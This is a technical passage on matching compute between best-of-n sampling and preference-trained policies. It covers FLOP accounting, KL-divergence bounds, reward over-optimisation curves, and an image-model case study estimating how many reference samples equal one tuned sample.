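Some responses require only part of this compute. Dong and colleagues filtered the responses in their GRPO baseline and trained on only 41.3% of them, but the policy still had to generate the rest. Generation used 9.37 of the run's 20.98 exaFLOPs. Counting only the responses used for updates would have missed more than half of the generation compute.

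The training data may also have taken compute to produce. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, train a model to continue from the beginnings of correct solutions to hard problems. To get these solutions, they sample from the base model until one is correct, which takes 1/p attempts on average if each succeeds with probability p. At a success rate of 1 in 512, finding a solution takes an average of 512 samples, while one round of SFT on it takes as much compute as three samples. Even with this sampling included in their total, they reach a given training reward with half the compute of their strongest baseline. In a comparison between DPO and best-of-n, the compute used to make the preference pairs cancels out if DPO and the reward model use the same pairs, but not if either has data of its own.

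### The published figure for Tülu 3

Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for 271,000 preference pairs. They don't show the calculation, but the formulas above allow a rough check. At 6P FLOPs per token, the estimate corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁸ tokens. Assuming one epoch, that is about 1,350 tokens per pair, or about 670 for each response with its prompt.

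This length is plausible, which suggests that the published figure covers the policy's training and leaves out the frozen reference policy. Adding the reference passes would raise the figure to 2.33 × 10¹⁹. But if the figure already includes them, the average length would be about 505 tokens, which is also plausible. Only the actual token count could show which reading is right. The estimate clearly doesn't assume that every response has the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, since that would triple it.

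Training time doesn't show which reading is right either. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 10 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. At the chip's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, that would allow about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Under the two readings, the GPUs ran at 6% or 8% of their peak. Both are low, but padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length), communication between GPUs and waiting for memory take time without adding to the FLOP count.

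In the units used above, 2.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough compute for about 2.1 million single samples, which have to be shared among all the prompts the model will answer.

### Inference-matched and total-matched budgets

Let c be the FLOPs that a method uses per prompt, including scoring, and A the FLOPs for the training it needs beyond the shared SFT model. If the finished system answers M prompts, a total-matched comparison requires

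c_ref + A_ref/M = c_tuned + A_tuned/M.

An inference-matched comparison drops both A/M terms and requires only c_ref = c_tuned. A total-matched comparison approaches this condition as M becomes very large. Any total-matched result depends on M, so it means little unless the researchers report M. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, compares 9.3 petaFLOPs (1 petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOPs) for a single query with 72,840 petaFLOPs for an entire DPO training run.

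Suppose the reference policy uses best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the tuned policy, the Tülu 3 DPO model, generates one sample per prompt. DPO training takes 2.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, including the reference passes. Training the reward model on the same pairs takes 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The table gives the largest n possible when total compute is matched, with and without counting the reward model's training.

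| Prompts answered | n if the reward model's training counts | n if the reward model already exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 304 | 1,215 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 121 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

At 100,000 prompts, leaving out the reward model's training compute is enough by itself to change the comparison from best-of-3 to best-of-12. The right choice depends on whether the developer has to train a reward model from preference pairs or can download a finished one. If the tuned policy comes from PPO with the same reward model, the choice doesn't affect the comparison, because both sides need the reward model and its training compute cancels.

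The formula also gives the number of prompts at which two fixed methods have used the same compute. Best-of-16 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model uses 26.7 samples' worth of compute more per prompt than one answer from the DPO-tuned model. Including DPO's training, the two methods have therefore used equal compute after about 78,000 prompts if the reward model already exists, or 19,500 if its training also counts. Searching for good DPO settings with fifteen full runs, the reasonable minimum in the previous section's checklist, would raise the number past a million. A comparison that leaves out this search should leave it out for both methods, since reward models need tuning too.

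Inference matching allows the tuned policy to generate more than one sample. Faria and Smith let their DPO model generate many responses and return the most common final answer (majority voting). This gives both sides similar inference budgets, and their plots leave out the compute used for DPO training. Voting needs no reward model, so the tuned policy could generate 38 responses with the FLOPs that best-of-16 uses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. If it gets only 16, the comparison matches the number of samples but not the FLOPs.

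### FLOPs and GPU-hours

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a method requires, whatever the hardware, while GPU-hours measure how long the chips were in use, including time spent waiting. The ratio between the two changes with the type of work. Generating text usually uses a GPU less efficiently than scoring a finished text, because the model has to produce tokens in sequence but can process existing ones in parallel.

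Dong and colleagues matched their training runs both ways. Their method, SOPO, and the GRPO baseline each ran for 632 steps. SOPO used 24.95 exaFLOPs against 20.98, an increase of 18.9%, mostly because of the teacher's hints. In GPU-hours the increase was only 10.6%, from 286.08 to 316.40. To find the point at which SOPO had used as much compute as the full GRPO run, they scaled the 632 steps by each ratio:

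632 × 20.98/24.95 ≈ 531 steps for equal FLOPs,

632 × 286.08/316.40 ≈ 571 steps for equal GPU-hours.

Matching on elapsed time would have favoured SOPO even more, by allowing it more than its 632 steps. It finished in 15.82 hours against 17.88 because it ran on 20 GPUs instead of 16.

The choice between 531 and 571 steps made little difference to SOPO's main result. Its score for locating unsupported passages was 62.96 at 531 steps and 62.74 at 571, compared with 59.49 for GRPO. Matching compute mattered more on the simpler task of deciding whether a text contains any unsupported claim, where the full SOPO run scored 84.65 and GRPO scored 83.03. At equal FLOPs, SOPO's lead shrank from 1.61 points to 0.69, with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.44. At equal GPU-hours it was 1.04 points, with an interval that also included zero. Extra compute may therefore explain part of the original lead. These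 intervals come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

Matching the number of training steps equalizes compute even less accurately. Chittepu and colleagues trained ordinary DPO and their own method for the same number of steps, but their method took 1.24 times as long because it needs additional forward passes to compare the strength of different preferences. By the 2P and 6P rule, it used 1.5 times as many FLOPs, assuming equally long texts.

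## Matching at equal KL divergence

Many published comparisons of best-of-n with preference training plot quality against KL divergence from the reference policy and compare the methods at equal KL rather than equal FLOPs. KL roughly measures how much of the reference policy's behaviour remains, and for best-of-n a formula gives it from n alone. The same formula can convert a tuned policy's KL into a number of samples, but that number doesn't convert training compute into inference compute.

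### The win rate and KL of best-of-n

A response's rank u is the share of the reference policy's responses that the picker scores lower. If two draws never tie, the ranks of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

A response of rank u beats a fresh reference response with probability u. Averaging over the ranks that best-of-n returns gives its win rate:

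∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

The same result follows from counting. Each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

For the KL, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so

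KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Neither formula depends on the prompt, the policy or the reward model.

| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.67% | 0.19 | 67.59% |
| 4 | 80.00% | 0.64 | 80.40% |
| 16 | 94.12% | 1.84 | 94.13% |
| 64 | 98.46% | 3.17 | 98.46% |
| 128 | 99.22% | 3.86 | 99.22% |
| 1,024 | 99.90% | 5.93 | 99.90% |

These win rates use the picker's own ranking to judge the responses. Under any other judge, n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound, because picking by a judge's own ranking gives the highest win rate under that judge. The KL divergence is the same however bad the picker is. Returning the alphabetically first of 128 responses would also move 3.86 nats from the reference policy, but the win rate would be about 50% if alphabetical order has nothing to do with quality.

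### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which papers had used for years as if it were exact, is in general an upper bound. It also proves that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. The derivation above assumes that draws never tie, but a real model can write the same response twice. Choosing one identical copy over the other doesn't change the distribution of responses, but the formula includes it as a change and so overestimates the KL divergence.

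Their example is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward model that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, its KL therefore tends to log 2 (about 0.69 nats). Its win rate tends to 75%, because half of the reference policy's answers are also 1, and a tie counts as half a win. At n = 1,024, the formulas instead give a KL of 5.93 nats and a win rate of 99.9%.

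The size of the error depends on how often draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the true KL falls short of the formula by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats at n = 16, but at n = 1,024 the bound is 2.1 nats, which is too loose to be much use. Once n is large enough that nearly every set of draws includes the top response, the true KL stops growing while the formula keeps rising with log n. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model asked for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that the error is negligible for most prompts, because a language model has a vast number of possible responses and gives each a tiny probability.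 The formula should therefore be safe to use for long chat answers but not for short factual ones.

The ibuprofen example has only three kinds of answer, so ties are common. As a result, best-of-7 has a lower KL divergence than the formula gives (0.90 instead of 1.09) and a lower win rate (83% instead of 87.5%).

For cases like these, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses ε, the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n returned:

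(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε] + (1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n].

In the two-answer example with n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46, while this estimate gives 0.50 and the usual formula gives 0.64. The estimate is conjectured never to be too low on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests found no exception.

A plot that uses the formula always places best-of-n at a higher KL than its true value, which makes it look worse than it is. If best-of-n is still ahead on such a plot, correcting the KL can only widen its lead.

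### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade-off

The last column of the table comes from a theorem by Gui and colleagues, who worked out the highest win rate that any policy can have at a given KL. A policy's win rate is the average rank of its responses. Maximising it under a KL limit is therefore the RLHF problem again, with the rank u in place of the reward. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(cu) and rescales, where c grows with the KL allowed. After some simplification,

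win rate = 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c,

KL = c × (win rate) − log[(eᶜ − 1)/c].

Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80.0% at a KL of 0.64. Setting the second formula to 0.64 gives c ≈ 4.92, and substituting this into the first gives a win rate of 80.4%. The gap is largest at n = 2, at about 0.9 percentage points, and falls to about 0.01 by n = 16. Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" in this sense.

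The two policies are so close because they reweight responses in nearly the same way. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, and the optimal policy by one proportional to exp(cu). Near the top of the ranking, where u is close to 1, log u is close to u − 1, so uⁿ⁻¹ is close to exp((n − 1)(u − 1)), which has the same exponential form. As n grows, almost all the responses that best-of-n returns come from this range.

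The result is about win rate, and best-of-n does a little less well if the aim is a high average reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average by more than σ√(2 × KL). For best-of-16, that limit is 1.92σ. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77σ above the mean, which is 92% of the limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the policy that maximizes average reward at a given KL divergence, for very long responses. It uses the KL formula as a bound to find the distance per token between the two policies.

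Both results assume that the reward model used to pick responses agrees with the judge used to evaluate them. Near-optimality is defined by the reward model's ranking, so a near-optimal method can still pick bad responses if that ranking is poor.

### Turning a KL into a number of samples

Except at very small n, the KL formula inverts to n ≈ e^(KL + 1) − 1. Each extra nat multiplies n by about 2.7.

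| KL of the tuned policy | n with the same KL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 402 |
| 10 | about 60,000 |

The conversion in the second column uses only how far the tuned policy has moved, not whether the movement improved anything, so it doesn't show how many samples one tuned answer is worth. Suppose a tuned policy at KL 5 wins 80% of comparisons, as judged by the reward model that best-of-n would use to pick its answer. Best-of-4 also wins 80%, so n* is 4, about a hundredth of what the conversion gives. An ideal policy would have needed only 0.62 nats for that win rate. The other 4.4 nats came from changes that don't raise the reward model's score, like the greeting in the ibuprofen example, or from an inefficient way of making changes that do.

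The conversion does set a ceiling on n*, because no policy at KL 5 can beat the optimal one at that KL, which best-of-402 nearly matches. So if the picker is also the judge and there are no ties, n* is at most 403, one more than the converted number. This ceiling is usually too high to be useful. With the 8-billion-parameter policy and reward model from the FLOP examples, best-of-402 uses as much compute as 689 single samples.

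The KL of a tuned policy is also harder to measure than that of best-of-n, because researchers have to estimate it from sampled responses. An error of half a nat changes the converted n by a factor of 1.6. Gui and colleagues consider KL very hard to estimate from a finite sample. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, using one off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth. DPO matched the win rate of a model trained to imitate best-of-8 only at settings that also changed the responses a lot in other ways, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL did not reflect these large differences in length. An equal-KL plot therefore compares an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n with a noisy estimate of the tuned policy's KL.

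### The 2022 experiment on over-optimisation

The best-known equal-KL comparison is the over-optimisation study by Gao and colleagues. Human evaluation would have required too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, separately with PPO and best-of-n.

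In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell as the KL grew. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd),

RL: gold reward = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at the reference policy's level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later.

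Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve predicted the new results well.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found RL to be "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n. RL needed more KL to reach the same gold reward, and over-optimisation also began at a higher KL. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with log n. Each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty, the KL from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

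The runs used no KL penalty, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. In a separate test with various penalties, the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same, and the penalty acted much like early stopping. PPO's other settings are a more serious concern because they were mostly defaults, and Gao and colleagues warn that different settings could produce different trends. The error in the KL formula biases the comparison against best-of-n, so it doesn't undermine the finding.

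When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward, despite being less KL-efficient. Comparing the methods at the same moderate KL would have favored best-of-n, while comparing each at its own peak would have favored RL. At 10 nats, best-of-n also drew 60,000 responses per prompt, while the RL policy drew one.

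### What later work adds

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its quality also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL curve above to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length during training changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. The result of an equal-KL comparison with DPO can therefore also depend on the KL chosen.

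Aouad and colleagues bring in something that Gao and colleagues varied but could not describe with a clean law, the amount of preference data. In their model, each prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant, and the preference data contain M comparisons. The average true reward can then rise by at most

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

At low KL, the first term is the smaller one, and the gain grows with √KL, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. At higher KL, the preference data don't hold enough information to make a further increase worthwhile. The useful KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, and best-of-n's KL grows with the logarithm of n, so the useful n should grow as some power of M. The paper's bounds put that power between a half and one, so a hundred times as much preference data would justify between ten and a hundred times as many samples.

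Their experiment repeats the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies the gold reward, the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M runs from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy and found the n at which best-of-n's gold reward peaked. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, and a line in log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the line in log M fit slightly better than the line in √(log M), so the exact form remains uncertain for that proxy.

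They also tested the solution to the RLHF objective, which is the policy that perfect training would produce, and the same law fitted it about as well (99.1%). They approximated this policy without training, using the exponential of the proxy's score to reweight the 8,192 responses to each prompt. Together with the theorem by Gui and colleagues, this suggests that the KL-inefficiency of RL in 2022 came from the training process, not from the objective. An ideal tuned policy would be about as KL-efficient as best-of-n. How far real training falls short of that depends on the algorithm and its settings, so there is no reason to expect a different recipe to show the same gap that Gao and colleagues measured in their PPO runs.

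### Blockwise selection

Blockwise decoding makes a best-of-K choice at every block. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the KL of a whole response is the sum of the average KLs of its successive parts, each given the text before it. Every block adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K, so Beirami and colleagues obtain

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × [log K − (K − 1)/K],

where the average is over responses that the search itself writes, and a final partial block counts as a whole one. The bound holds for any scorer. With a single block it reduces to the formula for best-of-n.

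A 500-token response in blocks of 50 takes ten choices. With K = 16, the KL bound is 18.4 nats, ten times that of best-of-16, although both methods generate the same number of tokens. With K = 2, it is 1.93 nats, close to the 1.84 of best-of-16. If the scorer is as large as the policy and keeps its cache in both cases, blockwise selection with K = 2 uses as much compute as 3.4 single samples, and best-of-16 uses as much as 23.4. Blockwise selection can therefore use about a seventh of the compute at roughly equal KL. Beirami and colleagues, citing the curves of Mudgal and colleagues, say it usually needs an n ten times smaller for a similar trade-off between reward and KL.

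The win rate of blockwise selection has no formula like the n/(n + 1) for best-of-n, because the scorer ranks unfinished text, and how well those ranks predict the rank of the finished response depends on the scorer. The optimal policy still sets an upper bound. At 1.93 nats, no method can win more than 94.7% of comparisons if there are no ties.

### Equal KL and compute

Best-of-n and rewind-and-repeat, two ways of sampling from the same policy, show how loosely KL can track compute. Rewind-and-repeat, which Beirami and colleagues compare with best-of-n, draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If a share w of the reference policy's responses pass, it needs 1/w draws on average. Its KL is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. The table uses w = 1/4 and includes the optimal tuned policy for comparison.

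| Method | Average draws per prompt | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, w = 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Optimal tuned policy | 1 | 1.40 | 91.0% |

Rewind-and-repeat beats best-of-n by 7.5 points when both use four draws, but loses by 3.4 points at equal KL divergence because best-of-n then gets ten draws. Best-of-10 and the optimal tuned policy would nearly coincide on an equal-KL plot, even though the tuned policy needs only one draw and no scoring.

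KL can also change while compute stays fixed. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always taking the highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* shows that if scores lie between 0 and R, its KL is at most

log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/β))].

With 16 draws and scores between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.90 nats at β = 1 and falls towards zero as β grows. These policies all generate and score 16 responses, so they use the same inference compute.

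The KL axis also doesn't show training compute. Two training runs can reach the same KL after very different numbers of steps, because the learning rate and the KL penalty affect how fast the policy moves. Readers can't work out an inference-matched or total-matched budget from such a plot unless the researchers also report n, the scorer's size and the length of training.

KL is still useful in a compute comparison as a limit on how much a method may change the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues treat a low KL as a sign that the policy's other abilities have survived, though this sign is imperfect because Gui and colleagues found that response lengths doubled. Developers who care about those abilities can set a maximum KL, find the settings at which each method reaches a given win rate within that limit, and compare the FLOPs.

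## Matching at equal quality

To compare the methods at equal quality, researchers need the exchange rate n*, which the FLOP formulas convert into compute. In the ibuprofen example, n* followed from the stated probabilities. With real models, researchers have to estimate it from samples, and the estimate depends on what picks the winning sample and who judges it.

### Estimating the exchange rate

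A single pool of samples is enough to estimate the quality of best-of-n for every n from 1 to 32, whereas running each n separately would take 528 samples per prompt. Researchers draw m samples from the reference policy and record the picker's score and the judge's verdict for each. For a given n, they find the sample the picker would return from each subset of n samples, then average the judge's verdicts on those samples.

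A short formula does this without listing the subsets. Sort the pool by the picker's score, highest first. The sample at rank j wins every subset that contains it and otherwise only lower-ranked samples. Its share of all subsets is

C(m − j, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each verdict by its share and adding up the results gives the estimate.

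Suppose the picker ranks five responses, and the judge's verdicts from top to bottom are good, bad, good, bad, bad. For n = 2 the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so best-of-2 returns a good response with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 for one random response and 0.7 for best-of-3. A perfect picker would rank both good responses first and reach 0.7 with two samples. For a perfect picker and yes-or-no verdicts, the sum simplifies to 1 − C(m − g, n)/C(m, n), where g is the number of good samples. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula, usually called pass@k, and its counterpart for graded scores. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the graded version is correct on average.

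To avoid bias, samples with tied scores should share the average of their verdicts, which is the same as breaking ties at random. No subset may contain the same sample twice. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) notes that drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low on average, since a repeated sample uses up a draw without adding a candidate. The pool should be larger than the largest n of interest, because at n = m there is only one subset and averaging no longer reduces noise.

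Averaging over prompts gives a curve Q(n), and n* is where it reaches T, the quality of one sample from the tuned policy. If the curve crosses T between a and a + 1 samples, interpolation in log n gives

log n* = log a + [(T − Q(a))/(Q(a + 1) − Q(a))] × log((a + 1)/a).

In the ibuprofen example, this gives about 2.5 samples instead of 3. A deployed system can't draw half a sample, but the fraction is useful for comparing settings.

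A bootstrap over prompts estimates the uncertainty. Each round resamples the prompts with replacement and recomputes both the curve and T on that sample. Resampling individual responses would make the interval too narrow, because responses to one prompt share its difficulty. If the curve never reaches T in a round, that round counts as infinite. When this happens in more than 2.5% of rounds, the 95% interval has no finite upper end, and researchers should report that end as above the largest n tested, such as "above 32". If the curve from the original prompts doesn't reach T, the result is "not reached", because extending the curve beyond the data would be a guess.

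A curve can also cross T and later fall below it. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) uses automatic verifiers to pick among chains of reasoning, and with several of the scores it tests, accuracy peaks at a small n and then declines. A published n* should therefore come with the whole curve.

### An exchange rate for image models

Bhatnagar provides the most complete worked example. It uses images rather than text, and a program could check the training reward, so its numbers are not estimates for chat models trained on human preferences. But the same procedure applies to those models, and several of the same problems arise.

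The reference policy is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The tuned policy is a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt asks for. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new test prompts in the same style, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", and generated 32 images per prompt with each model. For the 156 prompts that were hard for either model, each model generated 128 images per prompt.

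The picker was a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It answered one yes-or-no question, whether the image matched the prompt, and its probability of "yes" was the image's score. There were two judges. One was a vision-language model from a different family, which answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other combined an object detector with a colour classifier. An image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. The "perfect picker" chose images using the judges' verdicts, so its result is the best any picker could achieve by their standard.

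Bhatnagar fixed the main choices in a time-stamped plan, kept in a private repository, before generating any test images. The plan specified the picker, a budget of 16 images and a single primary test, which compared best-of-16 from the reference policy with one image from the tuned policy. It also set the reference policy's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, to whichever value worked best for best-of-16 on separate prompts. A fair text comparison would choose a temperature in much the same way.

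| Method | Correct images | n* |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, one image | 41.2% | |
| Tuned, one image | 68.0% | |
| Reference, best-of-16, vision-language picker | 58.8% | not reached by 32 |
| Reference, best-of-16, perfect picker | 75.6% | 7.5 |
| Tuned, best-of-16, vision-language picker | 77.8% | |

With a perfect picker, it took 7.5 reference images (n*) to match one tuned image, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 10.0. With the practical picker, best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind one tuned image (interval 5.7 to 12.8). At least one of the 16 images was correct by the judges' standard for 75.6% of the prompts, but the picker returned a correct one for only 58.8%, and doubling the budget to 32 raised this only to 60.3%. Poor picking therefore accounted for most of best-of-16's shortfall. Results were similar on a second image model, FLUX.1-dev, where n* was 6.4 with a perfect picker and the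 gap was 8.1 points with the practical one.

The exchange rate becomes unstable where the curve is flat. On prompts about objects that the training reward couldn't recognise, best-of-16 with a perfect picker was correct 91.4% of the time, and a single image from the tuned model was correct 92.8% of the time. The difference is only 1.4 points, but n* was 22.4, with an interval from 10.5 to above 32. In such cases, the difference in quality at a fixed n is easier to interpret, and it can be calculated even when no n* exists.

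The result also depends on how well the training went. Best-of-16 with the practical picker was 10.9 points behind the model from a third-party Flow-GRPO run. Another run, without a KL penalty, produced a weaker model that was correct for 58.1% of prompts, and best-of-16 matched it. A better picker can also close the gap. For models trained to render text in images, the training reward compares the text in the image with the requested words, so it is a good picker that anyone can run. With this picker, the reference policy matched the trained model at 5.6 images, according to the vision-language judge alone.

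Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, independently estimated the same kind of curves for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from pools of 128 images. They picked images by the evaluation score itself, which corresponds to Bhatnagar's perfect picker. On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, best-of-4 from the reference policy scored 0.34 and a single image from the Flow-GRPO-tuned model scored 0.24, so n* was below 4. When both models generated the same number of images, the tuned model led at up to 16 images each and fell behind at 32.

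Their explanation is that best-of-n relies more on the highest-ranked images as n grows, so training that improves typical images but not the best ones loses its advantage. But when they trained on one model of human preferences and evaluated with another, the tuned models kept about the same lead up to 128 images. Preference rewards are closer to what most language-model alignment uses, which is another reason not to apply the 7.5 figure to language models.

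### Prompts with and without a position

Bhatnagar's main result differed between the two judges. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind by the detector alone and 2.0 points ahead by the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had people judge the picker's choice from 16 reference images and one tuned image for each of the 398 prompts, without knowing which model had made which. By their judgments, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind (interval 0.8 to 10.3). For a second check, Bhatnagar drew new images under a plan written beforehand and found a gap of 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1). A third check was of the perfect picker, and in part of it a person searched up to eight reference images for a correct one.

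About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. The table gives the human-judged difference in points between the chosen reference image and one tuned image. Negative numbers mean the tuned policy was better.

| What picked the reference image | n | All prompts | No position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B picker, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
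| 8B picker, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B picker, second check | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker (both judges) | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker (both judges) | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

On prompts that didn't specify a position, the reference policy matched or slightly beat the tuned policy in every row. On prompts that did, it was 34 to 48 points behind, whichever selector picked the image. A person found a correct image among eight reference images for only 51.9% of the position prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92.4%. On the other prompts, three reference images were enough for a person to match one tuned image. The results from human selection are weaker evidence than the rest because the labellers saw each prompt's reference images one after another and stopped at the first they accepted,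 so each extra image gave another chance for a lenient mistake in the reference policy's favour.

The overall figures average these two cases, so they depend on the share of each kind of prompt in the test. If half the prompts had asked for a position, the results of the first human check would have averaged about 17 points behind instead of 5.5. The overall n* was 7.5, but by the automatic judges it was 3.9 for prompts that didn't ask for a position, and 32 images were not enough for prompts that did.

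On prompts about positions, the main problem was that the reference policy rarely drew the right layout. On prompts asking for three objects in three colours, a perfect picker choosing from 16 reference-policy images reached 66.1%, compared with 46.0% for a single image from the tuned policy, but the practical picker reached only 24.7%. A better picker would help with colours, but on positions it would have few correct images to choose from. With up to 128 tries, the tuned policy solved 20 prompts that the reference policy did not, 13 of them about positions. With 1,024 tries, the reference policy solved 10 of those 20.

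Best-of-16 took 16.4 times as much GPU time as one tuned image. Nearly all of it went into sampling, since generating an image took 1.75 seconds and scoring it took 0.04. Scoring takes a larger share when the reward model is large. In the earlier text example, a reward model as large as the policy raised the compute for best-of-16 to that of 27.7 single samples. For images, the GPU time saved by not using best-of-16 would offset each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The Flow-GRPO developers put their training at about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would take about 268,000 prompts to offset.

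### Why the two judges erred in opposite directions

The human labels show how each judge went wrong. If a share a of the images is correct, and a judge passes a share s of the correct images and a share f of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is

a·s + (1 − a)·f.

When s and f are the same for both methods, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). If such a judge is imperfect but passes correct images more often than wrong ones, it makes the gap look smaller without reversing it. The results for the first human check show that Bhatnagar's judges had different error rates for the two methods. In the last two columns, each pair of numbers gives best-of-16 first and the tuned policy second.

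| Judge | Best-of-16 | One tuned image | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | | |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The detector judge recognised a larger share of the tuned policy's correct images, which made the gap look about twice as large. The judge and the training reward both run a detector followed by a colour check, and they use the same colour classifier. Most of the imbalance came from prompts that mention colours. Replacing the classifier with one trained elsewhere only partly reduced the imbalance, so the shared classifier doesn't fully explain it. Training may have taught the policy to draw colours that this kind of check recognises easily, but Bhatnagar didn't test that.

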